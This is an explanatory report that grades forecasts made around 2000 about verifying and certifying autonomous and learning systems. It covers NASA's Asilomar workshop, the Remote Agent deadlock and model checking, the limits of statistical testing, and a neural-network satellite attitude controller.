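# Forecasts made around 2000 about assuring autonomous and learning systems, and how they turned out

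## What is being forecast and how to score it

Before software flies an aircraft or steers a spacecraft, its makers have to show that it is safe. For ordinary programs they do this mostly by testing. Around 2000, researchers and government bodies in the United States began to predict when makers would be able to show the same for two newer kinds of system: autonomous systems, which choose their own actions for long periods without human commands, and adaptive systems, the term specialists then used for systems that learn their behaviour from data. The learning often took place in a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure gradually adjusts. The best-known prediction was that it would take at least 20 years before such systems could be shown to be safe.

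This report examines whether the predictions came true and what their record suggests about the dates people now give for assuring AI. The forecasters who expected a long wait were right. By December 2026 a neural network had steered a real satellite, but Europe's aviation regulator had not finished its general rules for machine learning, and the American regulator had classed systems that keep learning in service as a matter for research. That summary leaves out an important distinction, because "possible to show that a system is safe" can mean a proof in a journal or a certificate for an airliner, and the two can be many years apart.

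### Four words for checking a system

Two German universities developed InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that reached orbit in January 2025. On 30 October 2025, a team used a neural network to turn it to a commanded orientation by changing the speed of three small flywheels. Software that does this is called an attitude controller, and *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the flight as the first successful in-orbit test of an AI-based attitude controller.

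Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes it as proof that the product meets each "shall" statement in the requirements. For the InnoCube satellite, such a statement might read "the controller shall bring the error on every axis below 1 degree and keep it there for 15 seconds." The team used this criterion to mark the end of a manoeuvre. On the first attempt the satellite met it after 114 seconds, which anyone with the telemetry can check.

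Validation means checking that the specification captures what people need from the system. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the team worked out its orientation in this flight by adding up gyroscope readings from a starting value they set themselves. "Below 1 degree" therefore meant within 1 degree of where the gyroscopes implied the satellite was pointing. That is fair for comparing controllers, which was the purpose. But an operator aiming the satellite at a ground station needs its true orientation to be right, and a controller could meet the 1-degree requirement while pointing the wrong way. The 1-degree figure came from the team's training target; the satellite's original mission required accuracy of only 17 degrees.

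Assurance is all the evidence and argument that justifies relying on a system, including verification and validation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines it similarly in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, as whatever it takes to justify the judgement that the risks are acceptable. A safety case sets out the evidence as a structured argument for one stated use. InnoCube's evidence included simulation, an analysis of possible failures, and a run-time monitor. A run-time monitor is a simpler, trusted component that watches the system in operation and overrides it when a safety limit is near. If the satellite spins faster than 20 degrees per second, the monitor switches the neural network off and leaves the satellite idle. This works because InnoCube's solar panels supply enough power even while it tumbles, but an aircraft in flight has no comparable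 safe idle state.

Certification is formal acceptance of the evidence by an authority that could have refused it. Djebko and colleagues report a successful experiment, which is not certification. In aviation, the required rigour also depends on how much harm a failure could do, on a five-step scale from no safety effect to catastrophic, so a certificate always applies to a particular use. Older texts may use the word differently. In December 2000, NASA engineers and verification researchers met at Asilomar, California, to discuss autonomous and adaptive systems. The organisers' account, *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems* (Pecheur, Visser and Simmons, 2001), uses "certification" to mean proving a system correct, as opposed to debugging, which means finding its errors. A prediction about certification in that sense is about mathematical proof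 and has little to do with regulators.

### Why autonomy makes testing harder

Ground staff traditionally run a spacecraft by sending it commands, so a tester can attach equipment to the command channel, send a test sequence and compare the response with the expected one. Pecheur explains in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* why this method stops working when the software is in control. An autonomous controller reads the sensors, decides and acts on board, and its actions change what the sensors read next. The tester no longer has a convenient point from which to put the system into a chosen situation.

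An autonomous program must also already contain a response to every combination of events it may meet, whereas human controllers can work out a response when something odd happens. An imaginary spacecraft with 20 components, each of which can be in one of three modes, has about 3.5 billion combinations of modes, even before considering the order in which things happen. By comparison, *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) reports about 611 documented pre-launch tests of Remote Agent, including one on the actual satellite. Remote Agent was the NASA software that took control of the Deep Space One probe in May 1999.

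A large controller can pass a test once and fail the same test later, because it runs several tasks at once and small differences in timing decide which acts first. Testers can control external events, but they usually can't control this internal scheduling. Remote Agent was tested extensively for a year, yet operators had to stop it within hours of its taking control because two of its tasks had deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The timing that caused the fault had never occurred on the ground. Duplicate computers protect against hardware faults because they wear out at different times, but a duplicate might not have helped here, since a second copy of the program would have contained the same design error.

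Researchers around 2000 therefore put much of their hope in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program or model has a stated property for every allowed input. One form, model checking, automatically searches all reachable states of a model for violations, including states produced by awkward timings. Its weakness is that the model has to be small enough to search and may leave out what matters. Pecheur points out that a property that holds for a system of four components may fail for five, so he compares model checking to testing, which also raises confidence without giving absolute proof.

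### What learning adds

Testing and proof both need a statement of the correct behaviour. The Asilomar participants saw that adaptive systems often lack one, since engineers mainly turn to learning when they have no good model of what they want to control. Visser and Pecheur, in slides with the same title as the workshop report, summarise a talk in which Rodger Knaus raised a different problem, that with neural networks, especially those that keep learning in service, there is no system to verify against a specification.

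A specification can be missing for a system's overall behaviour or for its individual parts. For overall behaviour, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of "reasonable" conduct, which people expect of a human decision-maker but find very hard to turn into requirements for a machine. InnoCube has a clear overall requirement, "below 1 degree", but lacks requirements for the individual parts. In conventional design, engineers derive each part's requirement from the one above it, so they can trace every part back to its purpose. Training breaks that chain, according to the FAA, because no single weight in a neural network can be traced to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) makes nearly the same point in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, so the difficulty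 remains after a quarter of a century of research.

The remaining option is to test the whole system. The workshop participants thought statistical black-box testing was the best method available for networks trained in advance, but they were unhappy with it because it guarantees nothing about untested cases. In orbit, InnoCube's flywheels sometimes ignored commands for up to about 20 seconds after start-up. The simulation had not included this delay, but the controller coped. That is good evidence about late-starting flywheels, but not about disturbances absent from both the simulation and the flight, and neural networks tend to fail on inputs far from their training data.

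The difficulty of the problem depends on when learning stops. Off-line learning ends before the system enters service, so engineers can examine a fixed system. On-line learning continues in service. The FAA calls the two "learned" and "learning" AI, partly because "on-line" now suggests an internet connection. InnoCube's controller learned off-line. The team trained a revised version after the first flight, but they did so on the ground and then uploaded it. Under the FAA's approach, every such revision needs its own assurance.

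With on-line learning, the system in use may differ from the one engineers checked. Menzies and Pecheur warned in 2004 that adaptation might make an earlier certification obsolete, and Leahy and colleagues raise the same concern twenty years later. Participants at Asilomar could not agree on what to require. For example, a flight controller that is relearning after a hardware failure may be briefly unstable, and a specification could either forbid this or require a return to safety within a set number of seconds. Pecheur and colleagues record general agreement that on-line learning is much harder to assure than off-line learning. A prediction about "adaptive systems" therefore covers two problems and may come true for only one.

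### What makes a forecast scorable

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been, but learned little. The first reason he gives is that forecasters often state their predictions too imprecisely for anyone to judge them. Even when a forecast is precise, the facts needed to check it may be hard to find. Open Philanthropy, which published the study, notes among other obstacles that forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence. Without that number, we can't tell from a single miss whether the forecaster was overconfident or just unlucky.

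A scorable forecast needs an event, a date and a threshold. In the forecast "By 2010 a space agency will approve a learned attitude controller for at least one crewed spacecraft", the event is approval, the date is 2010 and the threshold is one crewed spacecraft. A forecast such as "Autonomous spacecraft will soon be trustworthy" can't be scored because it lacks all three.

Many statements that look like forecasts are goals or conditional projections. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of an online textbook from OTexts, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as the available information allows, and goals as what people would like to have happen. An agency may set a target of 2015 to hurry its contractors while privately expecting 2025. If it misses the target, that counts as a failed forecast only if the agency also said it expected to succeed by then. A conditional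 projection, such as "a flight test by 2008 if Congress pays for it", can be tested only if the condition holds.

The most quoted estimate of the period, passed on by Pecheur and colleagues as "at least a 20 year horizon", needs separate treatment because it is a lower bound. It could have failed only if someone had solved the problem before about 2020, and it would remain true if the problem stayed open for another century. A forecast of "between 20 and 30 years" would have been riskier and would deserve more credit if it proved right. Quoting the estimate as "solved by 2020" turns it into a different forecast, which proved wrong.

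### Stages of adoption and grades

People who disagree about whether a forecast came true mostly disagree about how far adoption of a method must have progressed before it counts. Four stages of adoption cover the cases that matter here.

| Stage | What must have happened | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in research | Researchers have published a worked result on a model, a simulation or a small program | A proposal with no worked case |
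| Demonstrated on a real system | A team has used the method on a system doing a real task in its real surroundings | A trial in a simulator or on a laboratory copy |
| Accepted by an authority | A body with the power to refuse has accepted evidence from the method for a stated use | Draft guidance |
| Routine | Ordinary project engineers use the method as part of normal work | A series of special projects run by experts |

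A method's stage has to be given for a particular kind of system, because the same method can be at different stages for different kinds. When Pecheur wrote, chip designers already used model checking extensively, but for software it was mostly done by specialists working apart from the main project. The order of the stages can also vary, since a method may become routine without official approval in a field that doesn't require it.

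InnoCube belongs at the second stage, though flying a controller is easier than assuring one. The flight supports the team's combination of simulation, failure analysis and monitoring, but only for a small satellite in experiments of at most 15 minutes. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. Acceptance in aviation is some way behind, and EASA's two relevant proposals do not amount to it. EASA (2026) extended its proposed guidance to reinforcement learning only in June, in a draft open for comment until August. A more general EASA proposal on trustworthy AI dates from November 2025, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had still not responded to comments on it.

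A forecast is met if the event happened by the date and at the stage the forecaster meant. A forecast that gives only a lower bound on the date is met if the event did not happen sooner. A forecast is partly met if, by its date, the event had happened for only some of the systems in question or had reached only the stage below. It is not scorable if it lacks an event, date or threshold, if its condition never held, if the evidence is unavailable, or if its date has not yet arrived. Any other forecast is missed, even if the event happened later, though the length of the delay is worth recording. Goals can be graded the same way if they are still labeled as goals.

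Suppose an imaginary panel wrote in 2001, "By 2015 it will be possible to verify neural-network controllers for satellites." Suppose also that researchers verified such a controller in simulation in 2009, a team used their method on a satellite in orbit in 2014, a space agency first accepted the evidence in 2019, and only a few experts can do the work in 2026. If "possible" means shown in research, the forecast came true six years early. If it means demonstrated on a real system, the forecast came true one year early. If it means accepted by an authority, the forecast came true four years late, and is graded "partly met" because the demonstration came in time. If it means in routine use, the forecast missed, and the delay is still growing. A grader who chose among these stages after seeing the outcome could pass or fail the forecast at will. The grader should therefore take the stage from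 the forecaster's own words where possible, and grade each plausible reading separately where those words leave it open.

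## What specialists expected in 2000 to 2002

The 20-year estimate appears in the closing paragraph of the report on the Asilomar workshop, whose organisers had taken it from a different meeting. The report does not identify who made the estimate, explain the reasoning behind it or define success. The best guide to its meaning is what specialists said and wrote around the same time, including at the workshop.

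### The Asilomar workshop

NASA wanted spacecraft that needed less attention from Earth. It was planning more missions than its staff could watch closely, and signals take too long to reach distant probes for people to steer them. But its mission managers worried about the reliability of software that would act alone. Pecheur and colleagues therefore invited 42 people to Asilomar from 5 to 7 December 2000. Of these, 28 worked on verification and 14 on autonomous or adaptive systems. Half of the group came from NASA and half from universities and research laboratories.

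The verification researchers spent the first day hearing about systems that NASA hoped to use. David Kortenkamp of the Johnson Space Center described equipment that recycles air, water and food for a crew. He thought its controller would have to learn, because the equipment reacts to small changes in its biological processes. Don Soloway of the Ames Research Center presented a flight controller in which a neural network replaces the mathematical model of the aircraft. Pecheur and colleagues wrote in their slides summarising his talk that the mathematics of stability "lags years behind demonstrated controllers", meaning that engineers could already build controllers they couldn't prove stable.

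On the second day the participants split into three working groups. Thirteen people discussed "intelligent" systems, which reason from built-in knowledge, nine discussed adaptive systems, and sixteen discussed complex systems with many interacting parts. The complex-systems group never properly discussed its topic. Fourteen of its members were verification researchers, and one participant said the fourteen had spent the whole session justifying formal methods to the other two. The workshop's detailed judgements about learning therefore come mostly from the nine people in the adaptive group.

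Pecheur and colleagues concluded that autonomous and adaptive systems would be hard to verify and validate, especially as it was unclear whether anyone could do this for normal systems "with any degree of success". Airliners were already flying with a great deal of ordinary software that regulators had approved, so the participants seem to have had a stricter standard in mind than the regulators did. The slides end on a more optimistic point, that formal methods could now give real answers about real programs. The two views are compatible, because a tool can find errors in a program long before anyone can prove that none remain.

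### At least 20 years

Pecheur and colleagues report that a working group on formal methods considered verifying and validating autonomous and adaptive systems "a long term problem with at least a 20 year horizon". The group met at Ames, at the opening workshop of the High Dependability Computing Consortium (HDCC), which Carnegie Mellon University and NASA set up to eliminate failures in critical computing systems. The evidence for this forecast is one sentence in a report on a different meeting, where Pecheur and colleagues add that the estimate closely matched opinion at Asilomar. Their slides describe the consortium's view only as "an important long-term goal", without giving a number.

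The HDCC workshop took place on 10 to 12 January 2001, as the slides state, although the Asilomar report gives the same days in 2000. In a press notice, *Carnegie Mellon and NASA to announce details of consortium with industry* (2000), Carnegie Mellon University invited reporters to Ames on Monday 11 December to hear about the new consortium, and NASA issued a notice for the same event. A day later, Hazel (2000), in *Crash-Free Software*, told an online forum of programmers about a newspaper article that put the first planning meeting in January. A lecturer at the University of Washington then told a class in the winter term of 2001 about a workshop on dependable computing at Ames "last week". A 20-year horizon therefore runs to January 2021.

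The corrected date also affects how much weight the estimate deserves. Pecheur and colleagues call the HDCC workshop an unrelated event and its assessment independent. But the workshop took place five weeks after Asilomar, so the working group could have known what was said there. That would have been impossible if it had met in January 2000, eleven months before Asilomar.

The two meetings had several other connections. Ames supplied 16 of the 42 participants at Asilomar, nine of them from the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science, where Pecheur and Visser worked. The third organiser, Simmons, came from Carnegie Mellon. NASA had funded the HDCC's development with a $500,000 grant, according to SpaceRef's *Carnegie Mellon and NASA Establish Consortium With Industry To Address Problems*, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Ames had worked together on formal methods. But the consortium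 had twelve companies as partners, including IBM, Microsoft and Sun, so the workshop was more than a NASA gathering. Pecheur and colleagues don't name the members of the working group, so it is unclear how many had been at Asilomar. It is safest to treat the two judgements as the shared opinion of one research community.

That community also had some incentive to predict slow progress, since hard but worthwhile problems attract research money. The organisers joked about this in their slides, seeing room for "a lot of future research (and workshops)". Specialists in another part of NASA agreed that the problem was hard. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems*, a paper for a Goddard Space Flight Center workshop, Hinchey, Rash and Rouff (2001) argued that existing techniques worked well for large, monolithic programs but did not carry over to autonomous systems that do many things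 in parallel. This supports the view that the problem was hard, but is little help in judging whether it would take 10 years or 40 to solve.

Pecheur soon sounded more hopeful. In their later article, Menzies and Pecheur argued that enough methods were readily available to verify and validate AI software. He had not necessarily changed his mind about the 20 years, because a method can help developers find faults well before it can show that a system is safe.

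### Ideas for checking systems that learn

The adaptive group at Asilomar also discussed how engineers might eventually check learned controllers. Pecheur and colleagues present the ideas as options to investigate, without dates. Each idea still implies a forecast, because it could work only if something specific became possible.

Members of the group often complained that learned systems usually can't detect when they are outside their range of expertise. Some therefore suggested wrapping the network in ordinary code that stops it from operating outside that range. This assumes that engineers can describe the range, which is easy with one input. If the training data cover airspeeds from 100 to 200 knots, the wrapper rejects 230. With several inputs, each value may be normal while the combination is new, such as a low airspeed with a steep bank.

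In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues at Aston University and the safety assessor Lloyd's Register give a more refined version of this idea. They define the familiar region as the part of the input space where training data are dense, and recommend monitoring how unusual each new input is. They tried out their assessment guidelines on a product that scores sleep from recordings of brain activity. The product tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and its developers had not included a monitor to detect such data.

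Specialists also suggested checking systems while they operate. A planning program, for example, searches for a sequence of actions using rules of thumb, and may make mistakes. Checking a finished plan against a rule such as "never point the camera at the Sun" takes much less work than finding the plan. Engineers could then rely on the checked plan without trusting the planner. The equivalent for a system that learns in service is to repeat the verification as the system changes. Pecheur had proposed checking the affected parts before each change takes effect, but warned that the on-board computer might have very little time and memory for this. The implicit forecast was that the checks would become fast enough.

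The group also considered proving by induction that learning can never take a network out of a safe region. Suppose engineers have identified a set of safe settings for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the initial weights are in the set and no single learning step can leave it, the network stays safe however long it learns. Engineers would not need to predict what data the network will receive, but they would need to know which weights are safe, and that is difficult when nobody can say what an individual weight does. Participants suggested limiting how quickly the weights may change. By itself, this only delays the weights leaving the safe set, since many small steps in the same direction eventually cross any boundary.

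A bolder proposal was to certify a whole class of networks at once, by showing that a certain structure is safe whatever data it learns from. For example, a network might adjust an aircraft's rudder through a limiter that restricts the adjustment to 2 degrees either way. If engineers can show that the aircraft stays safe under every possible sequence of such adjustments, its safety doesn't depend on what the network has learned. But a network with so little authority may not help much after serious damage, when the pilot needs it most. For the proposal to succeed, someone would have to find a structure that is restricted enough to certify but still useful.

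Some participants questioned whether neural networks were the right kind of function to learn. A network is only one way of approximating an unknown function from data, and others might be easier to analyse. One speaker described a technique that builds the function from flat pieces called hyperplanes. A flat function over a rectangle of inputs always has its largest and smallest values at the corners, so with two inputs, checking four corners covers every point in the rectangle. No number of tests could do that for an arbitrary curved function. It was unclear whether a function made of a manageable number of flat pieces could control anything complicated.

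The remaining idea was to make testing more systematic by having analysts examine the learned function, divide the inputs into regions where it chooses similar actions, and write tests for each region. Suppose a rover has learned to ignore obstacles more than 10 metres away, brake gently between 3 and 10 metres, and brake hard below 3 metres. Testers would try all three regions and the boundaries between them. If the function also contained a tiny region in which the rover accelerated, random tests might miss it, but the analysis should find it. After a failed test, engineers would retrain the system and repeat the analysis, because retraining may move the boundaries. The implicit forecast was that analysts could find all the regions in a function that nobody wrote by hand.

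Several of these ideas require less than full verification. A wrapper or limiter restricts the harm a network can do without making the network easier to understand. Participants were also willing to accept weaker mathematical guarantees. For ordinary linear controllers, engineers typically prove that the system converges on the desired state. For learned controllers, the group suggested trying to prove only stability, which roughly means that a system starting close to the desired state stays close to it.

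### Doubts about learning in service

The group was much less confident about systems that keep learning while in use. Pecheur and colleagues write that the problem "may even be unsolvable as stated", because a controller is briefly unstable while it relearns after a hardware failure. Statistical methods may detect the failure quickly, but adaptation takes time, so proving safety at every moment may be impossible however good the tools become.

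Slow changes such as wear looked easier to handle, because a controller could adapt to them by continuing to learn at a low rate. But neural networks can forget old responses when their recent data are not representative. For example, a controller that learned continuously through months of level flight might lose some of its learned responses for landing. The participants agreed that monitoring would be important for on-line learning, although they weren't sure exactly what the monitor should do.

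For on-line learning, the people at Asilomar thought that the requirement itself might have to change before the problem could be solved. Their estimate of "at least 20 years" should therefore not be read as a forecast that research alone would eventually solve it.

### Autonomy without learning

Specialists had more concrete grounds for optimism about autonomous systems that don't learn. Pecheur focused on model-based systems, in which a general-purpose reasoning engine works out what to do from an abstract description of the equipment. Specialists can verify the engine once, and each project then only has to check its own description.

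Engineers at the Kennedy Space Center were trying this on a plant that would make rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere and run by itself for 500 days. They weren't verification experts, so they used a program that translated their description into the language of a model checker. According to the slides by Pecheur and colleagues, the checker gave exhaustive results even for models with 10^55 states. It handled large sets of states together, each represented by a logical condition such as "valve 1 is open", because no computer could visit that many states one at a time. This worked particularly well for this model because every state was at most three steps from the start.

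A correct description and a sound engine can still produce a bad decision. The engine uses shortcuts that may miss an existing plan, and its sensors may give too little information to identify a fault. Pecheur thought model checking could not handle the complete system. He proposed a compromise, "analytic testing", in which the real engine runs in a simulator while a test program systematically works through different faults and timings. This covers more situations than ordinary testing, but it runs slowly, so testers must limit it to a few typical missions.

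Pecheur expected developers to adopt model checking once it became "just another button next to the source-level debugger". He forecast routine use but gave a condition rather than a date. He was more cautious about learning. In the slides of another talk, he left neural networks and adaptive systems for further study and noted that continuous models, in which he included neural networks, would require new mathematics.

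### Research agendas

On 10 January 2001, the day the HDCC workshop opened, representatives of NASA, the National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency and other US government bodies listed the research they thought necessary for dependable software. Their report, the High Confidence Software and Systems Coordinating Group's *High Confidence Software and Systems Research Needs* (2001), said that nobody understood well how a move from human control to autonomy would affect dependability, and that existing safety techniques did not adequately cover adaptive systems.

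The agencies blamed a "disturbing lack of theory". Without theory, developers depended almost completely on testing, which was expensive and often missed some of the conditions in which a system could fail. Aerospace and aviation representatives had told the agencies that verification and validation took 50% to 60% of the industry's budget. *High Confidence Software & Systems* (Sastry, Gill and Koob, 2001), a briefing for a presidential advisory committee, lists two aviation workshops in 2000 among the meetings where the agencies consulted researchers.

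The agencies proposed moving from dependence on testing to "a comprehensive analytic framework". They also wanted better monitoring, so that designers would no longer have to rely entirely on making a system faultless in advance. Their agenda is a set of goals that shows what they thought was missing, but unlike the military plans of the period, it gives no dates.

A roadmap for safety-critical software, Lutz (2000), *Software engineering for safety*, comes closer to a dated forecast. It recommended work that "appears to be achievable in the near future", and one of Lutz's criteria for choosing a challenge was that significant progress should be possible within a decade, by about 2010. A later review, Heimdahl (2007), *Safety and Software Intensive Systems*, lists the five challenges she identified: easier access to formal methods for developers, better ways to analyse families of related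 products and off-the-shelf software, better testing, more use of run-time monitors, and closer work with neighbouring fields such as security and human factors.

After seven of the ten years, Heimdahl found the challenges "as valid today as they were" and only partially addressed. This was disappointing but not a clear failure, because "significant progress" could describe a partial solution. He then applied the same ten-year criterion to four problems of his own. One was that developers still could not adequately demonstrate that software met its safety requirements. Certification standards generally prescribed procedures and did not require direct evidence that the finished software was safe. Both roadmaps covered safety-critical software in general, so specialists were renewing their ten-year expectations for ordinary programs before they had much to offer for programs that learn.

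### How much testing can show

The participants at Asilomar regarded statistical testing as the best available method for networks trained in advance. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain how much such testing can establish. If a program has a probability p of failing each time it is used, the probability that it survives n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 99% confident that the true failure rate is no worse than p, testers need (1 − p)^n to be at most 1%, which requires about 4.6/p tests without a failure. That is 4,600 tests for a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. The tests also have to be representative of real use.

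Some nuclear protection systems have to meet the one-in-10,000 target, and a determined team could run that many tests. For flight control software in airliners, regulators' requirements usually translate into a probability of catastrophic failure of one in a billion per hour. By the same arithmetic, testers would need about 4.6 billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 525,000 years. Even with 1,000 simulators running continuously, the test would take more than 500 years.

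Software can be this reliable, or nearly so. Littlewood and Strigini cited estimates of about one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours for aviation and nuclear software. But that evidence came from long service, and an operator needs assurance before service begins. They thought a well-founded claim of "better than 10^-4" would be more useful than the 10^-9 label that some industries applied with little thought about the evidence.

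Reliability is even harder to demonstrate by testing for systems that learn in service. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the British nuclear industry treated any changed program as a new one, whose reliability had to be demonstrated from the beginning. If regulators applied that rule to a network that adjusts its weights during operation, every adjustment would reset the count of successful tests to zero.

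Further research on testing will not remove this limit, unlike the other obstacles that specialists described around 2000. To support a stronger claim, developers also need other evidence, such as a proof or a record of use in similar conditions. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that proving a program free of a certain kind of fault should increase confidence in it, but nobody had a rigorous way to work out by how much.

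### Neural networks as advisers

In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly of the University of York reported a "complete absence" of analytical methods for certifying neural networks. Networks were in use in medicine, industry and defence, but nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe. Where safety was at stake, developers therefore typically limited them to giving advice, which kept a person between the network and any dangerous action.

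Nabney and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding from two case studies that assessors could evaluate neural networks in practice if they treated the networks as statistical models. They saw a possible advantage in this, since safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure, which is also a statistical claim. However, their work covered only certain common types of network and problem. The product they assessed that was already in use, the sleep monitor, was a diagnostic aid for clinicians, so it fits Kurd and Kelly's description of a network in an advisory role.

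The two teams disagreed mainly about whether good test results are enough. Kurd and Kelly argued that a highly critical use requires analysis as well as testing, because testing a network as a black box cannot show that engineers have found every hazard. Judging by Littlewood and Strigini's figures, the teams seem to have each been right about different applications. Statistical assessment can support a modest reliability target for a network that no longer changes, but not the targets for an airliner's flight controls.

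Kurd and Kelly also set out what a safety case for a neural network would have to show. The network must compute the intended function, or at least a safe part of it, and must behave predictably and repeatably, without losing correct responses as it learns. It must not produce hazardous outputs, whatever its inputs. In some uses it must also cope with faulty inputs. They suggested that output monitors and limits might prevent hazardous outputs, much as participants at Asilomar had suggested wrappers. But to support the claim that the network computes the right function, they wanted analysts to be able to look inside it and connect its parts to a meaningful description of what it does.

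They did not predict when this would be possible. In the meantime, they saw a case for letting a network learn during development but not after it enters service, so that later changes could not invalidate the safety argument. A network restricted in this way cannot adapt to conditions its developers did not foresee, and the ability to do so was one of the main reasons NASA wanted adaptive systems.

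## Spacecraft software from 1999

NASA had already flown Remote Agent, an autonomous system that did not learn, aboard the Deep Space 1 probe. It deadlocked in May 1999, and verification researchers soon cited the failure as evidence that testing was not enough.

### Remote Agent and its tests

Ground staff gave Remote Agent goals instead of lists of timed commands, such as running the probe's ion engine for at most 12 hours or spending an hour a day working out the probe's position from pictures of asteroids. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how three programs divided the work. A planner turned the goals into a schedule and added any other tasks they needed, such as turning the probe to point its camera. An executive broke each task into commands and ran many tasks at once. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model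 of the equipment. If a switch appeared to be stuck, Livingstone suggested a repair, and if that failed, the executive could request a new plan.

The team tested the software on a series of increasingly realistic simulators. The crudest ran up to 35 times faster than real time. The most realistic used spare flight hardware, ran no faster than real time, and had to be shared with the rest of the mission. The team ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of these. As a result, they ran hundreds of tests on the crude simulators and very few on the realistic ones.

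Fixing errors became harder as the flight approached, because every change to the program required another round of tests. From January 1999 a review board had to approve each change, and it rejected 18 of the 66 proposals. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the flight plan so that the bug would not matter.

The planner needed extra testing after the mission shortened the experiment from six days to two, which left less slack between activities. A fault might force the planner to start again at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days. The team identified by hand 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and tested 88 start times at or between them, which exposed two more bugs. Participants at the Asilomar workshop later suggested a similar method for learned controllers, but Remote Agent's testers had the advantage of a planner model that people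 had written and could read.

### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. At about 7 the next morning, controllers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped, but the probe was healthy. They ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives achieved. They found the cause by late afternoon.

The two deadlocked tasks, here called A and B, belonged to the executive. Task A counted the signals it received. Before going to sleep, it compared its count with the latest total, and slept only if nothing new had arrived. But if B sent a signal in the brief gap between the comparison and the sleep, A slept through it. B then waited for a reply from A, while A waited for another signal from B. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which event happens first. The remedy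 is to put both the comparison and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

The engineers wrote this correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they had little time to test it and thought the deadlock was unlikely to recur during a short second run. Their caution was reasonable. Holloway, Denison and colleagues recall in *Six Years and 184 Tickets* that the Viking 1 mission on Mars ended when a software patch overwrote code the lander needed to communicate with Earth. Remote Agent ran for six more hours on the Friday with the flaw still present and achieved the remaining objectives. During that run, a lost message left it with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but this did no harm.

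### What model checking had found

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the executive in April and May 1997, two years before the flight. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, report that they reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and searched it with a model checker called Spin. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks. Each search took at most 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states. The team found five errors, four of them caused by unexpected timing between tasks. One was the same mistake that later stopped Remote Agent in flight, a gap between when a task checks for a signal and when it goes to sleep.

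After the deadlock, the Ames researchers tried to find its cause over a weekend without help from the people who had debugged it. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. It passed them to a second group without saying where it suspected the error, and by Sunday morning the second group had a model that reproduced the deadlock. Members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, so the exercise was not completely blind. Still, more than 300 hours of testing the whole system on the ground had not triggered the error.

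In his slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Pecheur says that verification had found the flight bug "two years ago". That is an overstatement, because the 1997 check found the same mistake in different code. After that check ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody checked it before launch. The Ames team had set out to evaluate a tool and did not have the staff to verify the whole executive. So model checking could have caught the error only if the project had routinely applied it to new code.

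The episode is weaker evidence about verifying autonomy. The five errors were in how tasks share a computer, and an ordinary program with several tasks can contain the same kind of error. Havelund and colleagues simplified the code into a model by hand and did not prove that the model kept all the code's errors. They also did not check whether the planner made good plans.

Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan checked part of the artificial intelligence itself, the model of the probe that Livingstone used. In *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, they automatically translated the model's several thousand lines for formal verification and found several minor bugs that extensive testing had missed. But they assumed that the reasoning engine worked correctly, and they left out the software's interaction with its environment because they thought nobody yet understood how to model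 it. Bernard and colleagues recommended using formal methods on the engines as well.

By 2000, researchers had demonstrated model checking on parts of one autonomous system, but NASA had relied on ordinary tests when it cleared Remote Agent to fly.

### Lowry's projection

In 2002, one of the Ames researchers estimated how many serious errors larger spacecraft programs would contain. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, began by dividing a program into modules of 100 lines. If every module interacted with every other, the number of interactions would grow with the square of the program's size. Real modules interact much less. Lowry therefore borrowed an exponent of 1.2 from research by the software engineer Barry Boehm on how cost and schedule grow with size. To set the overall level, he assumed 0.4 critical errors in 100,000 lines, based on recent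 Mars missions. The result is:

expected critical errors = 0.4 × (lines of code / 100,000)^1.2

Each tenfold increase in program size multiplies the expected errors by about 16. The formula gives 0.4 errors at 100,000 lines, 6.3 at a million and 100 at ten million. Lowry concluded that beyond 200,000 lines a mission had little chance of avoiding critical errors unless methods improved. At 200,000 lines the formula gives 0.92 expected errors. If errors occur independently, the chance of having none is e^(−0.92), or about 40%. That chance falls to about 6% at 500,000 lines.

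The table below applies the formula to code sizes that Lowry listed. The last column again assumes independent errors.

| Spacecraft | Lines of code | Expected critical errors | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassini (1997) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Mars Pathfinder (1997) | 160,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Space Shuttle (2000) | 430,000 | 2.3 | 10% |
| International Space Station (2000) | 1,700,000 | 12 | Almost zero |

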